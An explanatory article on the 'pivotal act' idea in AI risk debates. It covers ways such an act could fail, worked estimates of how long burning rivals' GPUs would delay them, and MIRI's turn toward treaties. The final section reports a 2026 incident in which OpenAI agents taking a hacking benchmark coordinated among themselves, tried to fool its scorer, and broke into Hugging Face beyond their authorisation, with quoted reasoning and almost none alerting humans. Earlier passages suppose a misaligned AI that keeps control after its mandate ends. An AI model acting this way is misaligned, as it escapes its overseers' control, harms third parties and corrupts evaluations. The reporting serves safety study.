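# Consequences of a failed or partial pivotal act by superhuman AI

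## What a pivotal act is and the ways it can fail

In debates about artificial intelligence, a pivotal act is a single action that ends the danger from uncontrolled AI or greatly raises the odds of a good outcome. In the usual version, a company or government builds the first controllable superhuman AI and uses it to stop everyone else from building an uncontrollable one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, developed the idea. Nobody has attempted such an act.

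Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is a system that could beat all humans at every kind of mental work. This definition follows *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), a Clearer Thinking podcast episode with MIRI's Malo Bourgon. Alignment is the effort to give an AI the goals and values its makers intend. Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs), that developers use to train and run AI.

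### Why the first group would have to stop the others

Suppose one laboratory builds a superhuman AI and keeps it under control. Other laboratories are some months behind, and not all of them are as careful. If one of them loses control of its system, everyone is harmed, including the first laboratory, so the first laboratory's care protects people only until the others catch up. Yudkowsky still argues this way in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), where he says that data centres in Iceland could produce the superintelligence that kills everyone even if every other country had outlawed them.

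MIRI (2017) laid out a fuller version in a fundraising appeal, reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that humanity needs a stable period to work out what such a future looks like, because anyone who hurried to lock in one conception of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes. That period can begin only after the end of the "acute risk period", the years in which advanced AI carries a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects). Some technology has to end the acute risk period, and MIRI expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) to arrive before any other technology that could. On this reasoning, the first project able to use AGI safely would have the means to end the danger but, with rivals close behind, little time to use them.

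The AI in this scheme would do only a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. MIRI wanted a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with no more capability than the job requires, because every further capability gives the developers something else to align and another point of failure. A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, corrects two misreadings. It explains that the reasoning described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if the future went well, rather than MIRI's own plan to build AGI, and that "minimal aligned" does not mean "minimally aligned", a licence to cut corners on safety. MIRI set demanding conditions for a project, including tight operational security, a technical lead long enough to allow substantial time for safety work, and trustworthy command, which meant that non-technical leaders would not interfere if the technical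 leaders needed to delete the code or abort the project. In 2017 MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all its conditions.

The argument for a pivotal act depends on several premises, and critics dispute more than one. The first is that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably be catastrophic, a central claim of Yudkowsky's that a reviewer for Lawfare judged unproven. Another is that slower, more cooperative ways of restraining rivals would fail. Andrew Critch disputes this in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, arguing that many people and institutions could together move the world onto a safer path, which would take more coordination but less extreme risk-taking.

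### The definition and the deck of cards

In *Pivotal act*, an article on the alignment website Arbital, Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference "a billion years later". This long time span excludes curing cancer, which would be a great good but, on his account, would leave the alignment problem unresolved and the world in as much danger from AI as before. It also excludes making a billion dollars on the stock market.

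Yudkowsky calls the phrase a "guarded" term, meaning that he asks people not to stretch it. He worries that researchers will stretch it to win funding. A grantseeker who wants to study robotic trucks might argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries start AI arms races. Each step may be true, but robotic trucks would be one small influence among thousands on humanity's prospects, and Yudkowsky wanted a term that people could not claim with such arguments.

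"Pivotal" originally covered every event on this scale, good or bad. Alignment researchers found they needed a precise term for the good events, and by late 2021 they used "pivotal act" only for those that guarantee a win or make one much more likely. They call the bad events existential catastrophes and use "astronomically significant" for both kinds. Because the newer usage depends on the result, a failed pivotal act is, strictly, only an attempt at one, and an act that only delays AGI does not qualify. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Raemon (2022) complained that people were stretching the term to cover anything that holds back AGI for a few years or decades.

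A pivotal act need not involve attacking anyone. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI makes digital copies of fifty human researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they do a century of work in less than four days. The act would be pivotal even if the copies failed to solve alignment, because it would replace researchers rushing in a race with researchers who have almost unlimited time to check their results.

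Yudkowsky illustrates what makes an act pivotal by comparing AI development to dealing a deck of cards. The deck holds a few aces, which are superintelligences, red for good and black for catastrophic, and many lesser cards, such as chess programs and voice assistants. The deal continues until an ace comes up or some other card stops it. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but would not change the game enough to be pivotal, and neither would a card that slows the deal by 1%.

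The Joker permanently prevents anyone from drawing an ace, so it removes the red aces as well as the black ones. Yudkowsky rates it astronomically significant but "not necessarily good". His list of possible pivotal acts includes an AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences, but he attaches conditions. In the "nice case", the prevention is temporary and the collateral damage is acceptable. An operation may fail to reach all the rivals, it may do unacceptable damage, or its effects may turn out to be permanent.

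### Four ways to fail

An operation can stop some rival programs and leave others able to continue. Suppose an AI wrecks the chips in every data centre it can find, but a military program keeps its own in an unlisted bunker. That program now has fewer competitors and a strong reason to stay hidden. Yudkowsky's recent writing implies that such a result is worth little. He argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the lives at stake, because everyone would still die, slightly later. That is true if nobody uses the extra time. If people use it to make progress on alignment or to agree on a treaty, a partial success could be worth a good deal, so its value depends on what happens during the delay as much as on the share of programs destroyed. Relevant examples include the standard hypothetical of an AI that burns every GPU, the Stuxnet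 worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Iraq's nuclear work after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981.

Others may also discover the operation before it is complete, or trace it to those responsible afterwards. If engineers find foreign code in a data centre's cooling system a week before it would have acted, their government knows that somebody tried to disarm it and has to guess who, and what comes next. Yudkowsky's case for open treaties explains why this is dangerous. He writes that many wars began because one side failed to predict when the other would use force, and cites a historical view that Hitler misread Britain's polite warnings over Poland in 1939. A treaty can announce in advance what will trigger a strike, but a secret operation gives no such warning, so its discovery is the kind of surprise he wants states to avoid. Stuxnet is relevant again here, as are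 the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites since 2025 and strategists' plans for sabotage between nuclear powers. The OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive in November 2023 involved no sabotage, but it is relevant to how far people trust an institution after a unilateral move fails.

In the third failure the AI is misaligned. Suppose an operator instructs an AI to hold back rival programs for ten years, but training has left the AI with a preference for staying in charge, and it keeps control when the ten years end. This risk is hard to avoid because an AI weak enough to be obviously safe cannot do the job. Yudkowsky remarks on Arbital that a rock with a sum painted on it is perfectly safe, but that most of the interesting tasks require general cognitive ability. For him, the central question for limited AI is therefore which pivotal act would let developers build a much safer system,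 one that does that act and not certain others. A MIRI reply in the discussion under *Two clarifications* distinguishes two kinds of limited system. One does not try to find solutions its makers do not want. The other searches for them and fails only because of obstacles such as too little hardware, so its makers are in trouble as soon as it turns out more capable than they expected. The closest real event is the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, though it was on a far smaller scale.

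Finally, an operation can do everything its operators asked and still go wrong, because nobody can correct its mistakes. Suppose an AI enforces a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the wording of the ban also outlaws a class of medical research, and the AI's instructions forbid anyone, including the operators, to amend the text. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) describes a real error of this kind. In November 1982, NASA engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, including one to fix the mistake. The same risk applies to the proposal for a permanent ban enforced by an AI. MIRI would count even a flawless permanent ban as a loss, since its strategy update for 2024 said it would be an enormous tragedy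 if humanity never developed superintelligence.

### Where the idea stands in 2025 and 2026

The people who developed the idea of a pivotal act no longer put their hope in it. MIRI (2024) dated the change to 2023. Its chief executive wrote that, until recently, the organisation had seen much more hope in "some AI-alignment-mediated solution to AGI proliferation", because the difficulties of an international agreement were so obvious. He did not use the words "pivotal act", but the description closely fits the 2017 scheme. He said MIRI changed its view because it had less hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and because the public and policymakers had responded better than it expected to warnings about extinction.

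MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to. The chief executive wrote that such efforts seemed very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan seemed even less likely to. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote, arguing that MIRI's advantage in the longer run lay in research.

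The position has hardened since. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which, The Decoder reported, came with a call for a global AI shutdown. That August, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) drew on MIRI's research to propose a treaty and an international body to monitor AI development, but conceded that verifying compliance would be hard. In May 2026 MIRI still warned that a superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely bring catastrophe, and pointed to calls for an international ban. Yudkowsky's April 2026 essay outlines such a ban. States would gather specialised chips into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. If a country built an unmonitored data centre and diplomacy failed, the allies would destroy it with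 conventional weapons.

The proposed treaty keeps much of the original idea. Yudkowsky still holds that a ban has to work everywhere to accomplish anything, and he still accepts force as the last resort. But governments would now act openly under a public law, instead of one project acting with a powerful AI. Such a ban can still fail in part, since a hidden data centre would defeat it, and a strike on a nuclear state could still bring retaliation, though Yudkowsky thinks this unlikely. The treaty does remove the need to trust an untested superhuman system with the operation. MIRI's stated reasons for the change do not refute the 2017 argument. It gave up on finding technical solutions in time, so someone who thought alignment was nearly solved could still accept that argument and its conclusion.

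Outside MIRI, the debate has also moved toward agreements between states, though not always toward a halt. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a July report calling for the United States and China to accept a "verified slowdown", which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. A few writers still defend the pivotal act. LessWrong's list of posts under the heading *Pivotal Acts* includes one from August 2025, by the user otto.barten, that urges readers to reconsider the idea and offers a revised version. The post drew two comments. The list has no entry from 2026, but this is only a rough sign of interest, since writers do not label everything they post.

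### Why the evidence comes from analogies

No attempt at a pivotal act is on record, so the evidence must come from events that resemble one part of the problem. AI agents have exceeded their instructions, but none was running a worldwide operation to suppress rivals. States have sabotaged and bombed each other's weapons programs without the help of a superhuman planner. Yudkowsky and Scher also argue by analogy when they cite nuclear non-proliferation and arms control as precedents for a ban on superintelligence.

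Cases like these can show that something is possible, such as a government secretly rebuilding what an enemy has bombed, but not how often it would happen to an operation run by a superhuman AI. Such an AI might find hidden sites that inspectors and spies would miss, in which case history makes partial failure look too likely. Or the rivals might have strong AI of their own and hide better than any past program. The record is also biased, because the covert operations that historians can study are mostly the ones that somebody exposed.

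Yudkowsky's essay on irretrievability adds a harder objection, that experience with weaker systems may not carry over to the first superhuman one, though he aims it at AI developers who trust that it will. NASA had earlier probes and ground tests to draw on and understood the physics very well when it launched the Mars Observer in 1992, but it lost contact with the craft 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that propellant vapours leaked slowly into the feed lines for eleven months and exploded when the engine restarted, a condition that no test on Earth had reproduced. Experience can also mislead, as when French generals drew on the First World War to plan the Maginot Line, the chain of forts meant to stop a German invasion, and misjudged how quickly an army could cross the Ardennes forest.

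The same objection applies to any forecast about pivotal acts that is based on the centrifuge and reactor cases. A pivotal act has to work the first time, and Yudkowsky considers novelty a source of failures, so the lack of a close precedent weakens the case for expecting success more than the case for doubting it.

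## Burning every GPU: the standard example and what a partial success would leave

Nobody has attempted a pivotal act, so discussions of one usually start from an imaginary operation in which a powerful AI burns every GPU in the world. Rivals would then have no hardware on which to train a dangerous system. Yudkowsky gave the example its best-known form in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He uses it only to show how powerful an AI a pivotal act would need, and does not advocate carrying it out. The example also makes it possible to roughly quantify a failure, because analysts publish estimates of how many AI chips exist and how fast the stock grows.

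### What the AI would have to do

The AI would first have to find the chips. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. The H100 is a data-centre GPU that analysts use as a common unit for comparing chips. Most of the chips sold are in data centres, but others are in university clusters, company server rooms and warehouses, or in transit to customers.

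The AI would then have to reach the GPUs. Yudkowsky imagines nanomachines, microscopic devices that would hunt them down in the open world. He thinks an AI could produce such machines even without hands. In his sketch of how a hostile AI might attack, it emails DNA sequences to companies that send back proteins, then bribes or persuades an unwitting person to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds the nanomachines. In a pivotal act, the operators would permit the AI to build something of this kind.

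The nanomachines would have to distinguish GPUs from other electronics, destroy them without hurting people nearby, and do this everywhere before owners could move their chips to safety. Afterwards, something would have to stop chip factories from making replacements. Yudkowsky thinks the complicated environment would make the task "needlessly difficult to align", and he would choose a different act.

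Yudkowsky chose burning all GPUs as his example because he could deny advocating it. He believes that every known pivotal act lies outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people are willing to discuss as acceptable. If somebody is outraged by the example, he can answer that it is only "a mild overestimate" of the power needed to stop others from destroying the world within six months or three years. He points out that if it were not an overestimate, it would be the smallest act that works, and he could not deny wanting it. *AGI Ruin* does not name the smaller act, so readers cannot check how mild the overestimate is.

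Yudkowsky also tests alignment proposals by asking how they would help align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He finds that many proposals produce a system too weak to do this, and that those that allow a strong enough system do not make it easy to align.

### Why he thinks no weaker act would do

Yudkowsky holds that the AI could not be given an easier job instead, because no "pivotal weak act" exists. Such an act would have to be something an AI could do while still too weak to be dangerous, that people cannot already do without AI, and that would stop every other AI from destroying the world a year later.

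The argument is that rival developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who want to stop them, so if a modest tool could stop them all, people could probably do the job today, and they cannot. If the job takes ideas that people could not have found, then the AI that supplies those ideas is outthinking them, and they can no longer rely on its weakness for safety. Narrow training does not help either, because skills generalise. Yudkowsky's comparison is that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Similarly, an AI that can design machines to destroy GPUs can design machines to destroy other things.

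He also rules out checking the AI's plan before carrying it out. If people could fully understand the plan in advance, the AI would be much weaker than they are in that field, and it would not have found a way to stop every rival. His example of a safe use of AI that would achieve nothing is a language model posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. Facebook's AI laboratory would still destroy the world six months later.

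This reasoning is persuasive against the hope for a single clever trick, but less so against large amounts of ordinary labour. Hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI no cleverer than a good engineer might do things that people could do in principle but never in the time available, such as tracing every large shipment of chips. The likely reply is that rivals would have similar systems working for them. Some solutions are also hard to find but easy to check, as mathematical proofs often are. Yudkowsky's argument needs the further claim that no such solution would stop rivals, and his main evidence is that people have looked for one that would and haven't found it.

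In the same list he rejects the option of not building the technology. He argues that if the powerful actors all held back, weaker ones would build it later unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. The treaty he now favours is meant to achieve much of that halt by human means.

### One try, for two reasons

Yudkowsky argues more broadly that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI so capable that it would kill everyone if misaligned. His examples include an AI that is smart enough to build nanotechnology and has permission to do so, and one that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. Developers can learn a good deal from weaker systems beforehand, but they would not survive a failure on this try to correct it.

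He thinks people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries to find out which ideas work. They have much less time, in his view, because he expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He considers either the time limit or the lack of retries alone a terrible threat to humanity.

The GPU example adds a more practical reason why there is only one try. Machine-learning systems usually acquire a skill by attempting it repeatedly. "You don't get 1000 failed tries at burning all GPUs", Yudkowsky writes, because people will notice. The AI would therefore have to learn on tasks that are safe and easy to repeat, and both its skill and its good behaviour would have to carry over to a real operation it had never practised.

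A failed attempt by a powerful, misaligned AI would leave nobody alive to try again. If the AI were aligned but not capable enough, it would burn some data centres and miss others. Everyone would survive, but the operators would have lost the advantage of surprise. Owners would scatter and guard their remaining chips, and a government that saw the fires as an attack might respond with force.

Critics of the first-critical-try argument can object that no sharp line separates safe systems from dangerous ones, so developers could approach danger in small steps and learn at each. Yudkowsky answers that more capable systems have options that weaker ones lacked, so some problems first appear in dangerous systems, or return there after developers thought they had fixed them. He counts deliberate deception of the developers as one such problem. He grants that researchers could try to provoke these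 problems early, in the laboratory, and that this would help if they guessed correctly which ones to provoke. The disagreement is therefore about how closely the last safe system resembles the first dangerous one.

### The harm his bar would allow

Early in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept an AI that could carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He is arguing that alignment is hard even by this very low standard, and he adds that anyone who met it could probably bring the chance below 5 percent with slightly more effort. Still, the standard is a claim about how much harm is acceptable, and its implications depend heavily on what one expects to happen otherwise.

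Suppose an operation only just meets this threshold in a world of about 8 billion people. In the worst case, it has a 50 percent chance of killing everybody and a 50 percent chance of killing nearly a billion, for about 4.5 billion expected deaths. In the mildest case, it has a 50 percent chance of killing just over a billion people and otherwise kills nobody, for about 0.5 billion expected deaths. If nobody attempts a pivotal act, expected deaths are 8 billion multiplied by the baseline risk, which is the chance that everybody dies without one. The worst case therefore has fewer expected deaths than doing nothing only if the baseline risk exceeds about 56 percent, and the mildest only if it exceeds about 6 percent.

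Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is close to certain on the present course, so for him even the worst version is an improvement. Someone who puts the baseline risk at 5 percent should reject even the mildest version. Counting only deaths also leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. They matter a great deal to Yudkowsky, and including them would count against the worst version as well as against doing nothing.

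### What would stop working

The bar concerns people the AI might kill, but an operation that went exactly to plan would do a different kind of damage, because most AI chips do not serve the developers it is meant to stop. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the main laboratories inside Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller language-model companies and to systems for generating sound and images, for biology and for robotics. Much of it went to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see online. These took roughly half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025, according to third-party estimates. Google has reported that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents capacity to other companies.

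Chatbots and coding assistants would stop working at once, along with the products that other firms have built on rented chips. Public research would also suffer, since some government supercomputers use GPUs. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, held 27,648 Nvidia GPUs and was the leading AI supercomputer of 2019, as Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) report in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They estimate that the hardware for xAI's Colossus, which has 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion, or $35,000 a chip. At that price, replacing the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would cost $700 billion, though newer chips cost less for the same computing power.

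Few of these services keep anyone alive, so the direct death toll might be small, depending on what the AI takes "GPU" to mean. Phones, laptops and many cars contain small graphics processors, and an AI that burned those too would cut people off from emergency calls and payments. An AI that read "GPU" narrowly would leave many AI chips working. Nvidia's chips make up just over 60 percent of total AI compute, by Epoch AI's count, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with their own chips, which are not GPUs. To do what its operators wanted, the AI would have to understand that "every GPU" meant every chip useful for training large models, and no others.

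### How much time a partial burn buys

Suppose the AI destroys only some of the rivals' chips. A simple formula gives a first estimate of the delay. Researchers use the term effective compute for the computing power that goes into training, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data. Let rivals have effective compute C before the operation, and let the AI destroy a fraction f of it, leaving (1 − f)C. If what is left grows g-fold a year, then after t years it amounts to (1 − f)C × g^t. It is back at C when g^t = 1/(1 − f), which gives

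t = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The same t is the delay to every later milestone, since the rivals would follow their old growth curve t years behind schedule.

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. With g = 2.5, destroying 90 percent of rival compute would set rivals back 2.303/0.916 years, or about 30 months. But rivals' software would also improve. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling cost of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, to estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Multiplying the two rates gives g = 7.5, which shortens the delay to about 14 months.

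More recent figures imply an even shorter delay. Epoch AI reports that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about the same rate. This growth may slow, because Epoch AI also finds that the capacity manufacturers add each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a roughly sixfold surge in 2023. If that continues, growth of the total stock will settle near the lower rate.

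Estimates of software progress differ much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold, with results for individual model families ranging from no improvement to 50-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from two to 50. Rivals recovering from an attack would partly be repeating work already done, which is easier than advancing the frontier. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing capability might fall 60-fold a year, a figure that depends on subjective weights for different capability levels.

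The table gives the delay in months under each assumption. It is illustrative arithmetic, not a forecast.

| Assumed yearly growth of rivals' effective compute | g | 50% destroyed | 90% destroyed | 99% destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading supercomputers, no software gains | 2.5 | 9 | 30 | 60 |
| The same, with threefold software gains | 7.5 | 4 | 14 | 27 |
| All AI chips since 2022, no software gains | 3.3 | 7 | 23 | 46 |
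| The same, with sixfold software gains | 20 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| The same, with tenfold software gains | 33 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| The same, with sixtyfold catch-up gains | 198 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Destroying 99 percent of rivals' compute delays them twice as long as destroying 90 percent, because each tenfold cut in the compute that survives adds the same delay. At g = 20, each tenfold cut adds about nine months, and even leaving only one working chip out of 20 million would delay rivals by less than six years. A ten-year delay is possible if rivals grow more slowly, but at g = 2.5 the AI would still have to destroy 99.99 percent of their compute.

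A nine-month delay may still be worth having, because it would add substantially to the two years that Yudkowsky estimates separate the first dangerous developer from the next five. But alignment researchers also need chips for their experiments. If the AI burned the operators' chips along with everyone else's, much of that research would have to wait for the same factories to make new ones.

### Factories, concentrated survivors and rebuilding

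Factories make new chips, and their output does not depend on how many earlier chips still work, but the formula assumes that new chips grow out of the surviving ones. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so factories made about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that year. After a complete burn that spared the factories, production at the 2025 pace would replace the entire stock in 18 months, or in about eight months if output kept growing 2.5-fold a year. The formula gives an infinite delay for this case. The hardware-only figures in the table are therefore too long if the factories survive. Even after the stock had recovered, the gap with a world without the burn would keep closing, because the lost chips would be an ever smaller share of all the chips made.

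To delay AI development by years, an AI would have to destroy the chip factories as well, and probably the machines that equip them. Growth in the number of GPUs would then drop to almost nothing, and the delay would depend on how long it takes to rebuild a chip industry. The harm would be much greater, since these factories and their suppliers also serve makers of phones, cars and hospital equipment.

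Chip owners would also rebuild under better conditions than the first time. Pilz and colleagues expected electric power to become the main limit on the growth of AI supercomputers. If only the chips burned, the power lines, cooling plants and buildings would remain available for replacements. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, and by late that year it took weeks. Governments might add emergency money, and the sixfold surge of 2023 shows how fast new capacity can grow when buyers urgently want it. Private investors, however, might hold back for fear of another burn. Epoch AI puts spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, most of the operating profit of the large cloud companies, and these companies seem unlikely to spend that much again on hardware that might also burn.

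The formula also treats rivals as a single body, when it should consider the best-supplied program left. Ten percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 was 2 million H100-equivalents, more than the 1.7 million that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at that date. If one developer owned the entire surviving tenth, it would have lost nothing and would face no competition. Even 1 percent is 200,000 H100-equivalents, as much as the largest data centre in the world held in February 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the largest training runs above 10^26 operations. A cluster of 200,000 H100-equivalents could perform that many in under six days at its theoretical top speed, though a few weeks is more realistic because real runs reach only part of that speed. The surviving chips would have to be in one place or well connected, but Pilz and colleagues think companies may increasingly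 spread a single training run over several sites.

The ownership and location of AI compute give some idea of how hard it would be to leave no such cluster. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so an operation against five companies could reach most of it. Finding the buildings is harder, as the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* hold only an estimated 44 percent of the total. An AI that destroyed all of those sites and nothing else would gain less than eight months at g = 2.5 and little more than two at g = 20. About 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. An American government could therefore close most of the world's AI data centres by law, without any superhuman AI, while a Chinese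 operator would have to attack another nuclear power to reach them.

The assumption about software may err in the other direction. *A Rosetta Stone* and most similar estimates come from a period when computing power grew quickly, and some of the gains may depend on that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage widened as training runs grew, from about sixfold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If most software progress works like this, rivals who had lost 99 percent of their chips would also lose part of the benefit of their better algorithms, and their recovery would be slower than the table's estimates. The evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at around 10^18 operations and modern training runs are far larger.

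Burning every GPU would still leave what people know and the finished models stored on disks elsewhere. Developers can use a finished model to train a smaller one with much less compute, a technique called distillation. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT and needed about 3 percent of its training compute. A rival with a copy of a strong model and a few thousand chips could therefore recover much of its position without repeating the original training run. To prevent that, the AI would have to find and delete the copies as well.

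### Whether any operation could reach every chip

Many engineers would say that even the 99 percent column is unrealistic, because no operation reaches every adversary. If the AI attacks through software, it needs a flaw in each operating system and version on the targets, including private code that no outsider has seen. Some networks have no outside connection, and spare chips sit unplugged in boxes. A program that acts as soon as it arrives alerts the operators of targets it has not yet reached, while one that waits for a signal fails wherever the signal doesn't arrive. Software also seldom physically destroys a chip. Stuxnet, which two governments are thought to have aimed at a single Iranian plant, wrecked only some of its centrifuges.

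A physical attack avoids these problems but has others. Nobody has built machines like those in Yudkowsky's example. Designing them is a small part of the work, and even with a brilliant design, building them would involve waiting for parts, fixing wiring mistakes and testing for months. Meanwhile, suppliers, employees and the local government would notice a strange and very expensive project, and some of them would talk.

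The reply is that such objections judge a superhuman AI by what people can do. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable system to need little human infrastructure, which his story about mail-order proteins is meant to show. He recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, an objection he heard less often after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did it. He also compares people judging an AI's plan to someone in the thirteenth century studying the design of an air conditioner. They could examine every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine depends on laws of physics they do not know.

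AlphaFold is good evidence that AI can solve design problems that looked out of reach, but much weaker evidence that an AI can skip building and testing, where the engineers place most of the difficulty. If the reply is right, success also becomes more dangerous, because an AI that can find every chip on Earth, including those in secret military sites, and destroy them all before anyone reacts could do nearly anything else to the world as well. An AI too limited for that is easier to trust but more likely to leave a partial burn. Operators who choose a weaker system for safety therefore accept a higher chance of the outcomes in the table.

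The AI would most easily find large commercial data centres, whose owners publish their locations, so the surviving chips would disproportionately be at sites that someone had worked to hide. Suppressed work also tends to move into secret, as Iraq's nuclear work did after the Osirak bombing. The operators could not measure how many chips had survived, because hidden sites would be missing from any list they could check. They would have to rely on the AI's own report that it had finished.

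## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026: when an AI exceeds its mandate

An operator who sends an AI against rival programs has to trust it to attack those programs and nothing else. The closest real test of that trust came in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Each agent was a copy of an OpenAI language model that worked through a task on its own by running commands on a computer. Nobody had ordered the attack, which OpenAI's technical report of 26 August described as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

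### From a test to an attack

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, to prove it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

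Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that nobody could break into 30 to 40 percent of the practice programs through the specified flaw, and OpenAI found 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try methods outside the rules.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but on 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the resulting message board and exchanged more than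 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained them. But agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check, so they began looking for ways to fool it. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers, hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack. Within two days they had run their own code on dozens of servers and copied private code and data.

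Wijk and colleagues at METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and that stealing answers mattered less. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, and Hugging Face's investigators also thought the agents were looking for them. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, since many agents already had their flags and were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. If it is right, the agents reached Hugging Face through a series of steps that each seemed reasonable given the one before. They needed to pass the test, passing seemed to require fooling the scorer, fooling the scorer required knowing how it worked, and Hugging Face might hold clues. What they ended up doing was of no use to OpenAI and did not improve their scores.

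### What the agents knew

METR's investigators, who had access to the agents' written reasoning, found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Early reports had suggested that the agents did not know they were doing anything wrong. Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that they might not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said the agent had not been trying to break things.

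A few agents refused. Others held back on particular points. For example, one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and another vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security. Both agents were using hacked infrastructure at the time. No agent tried to alert a human. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it.

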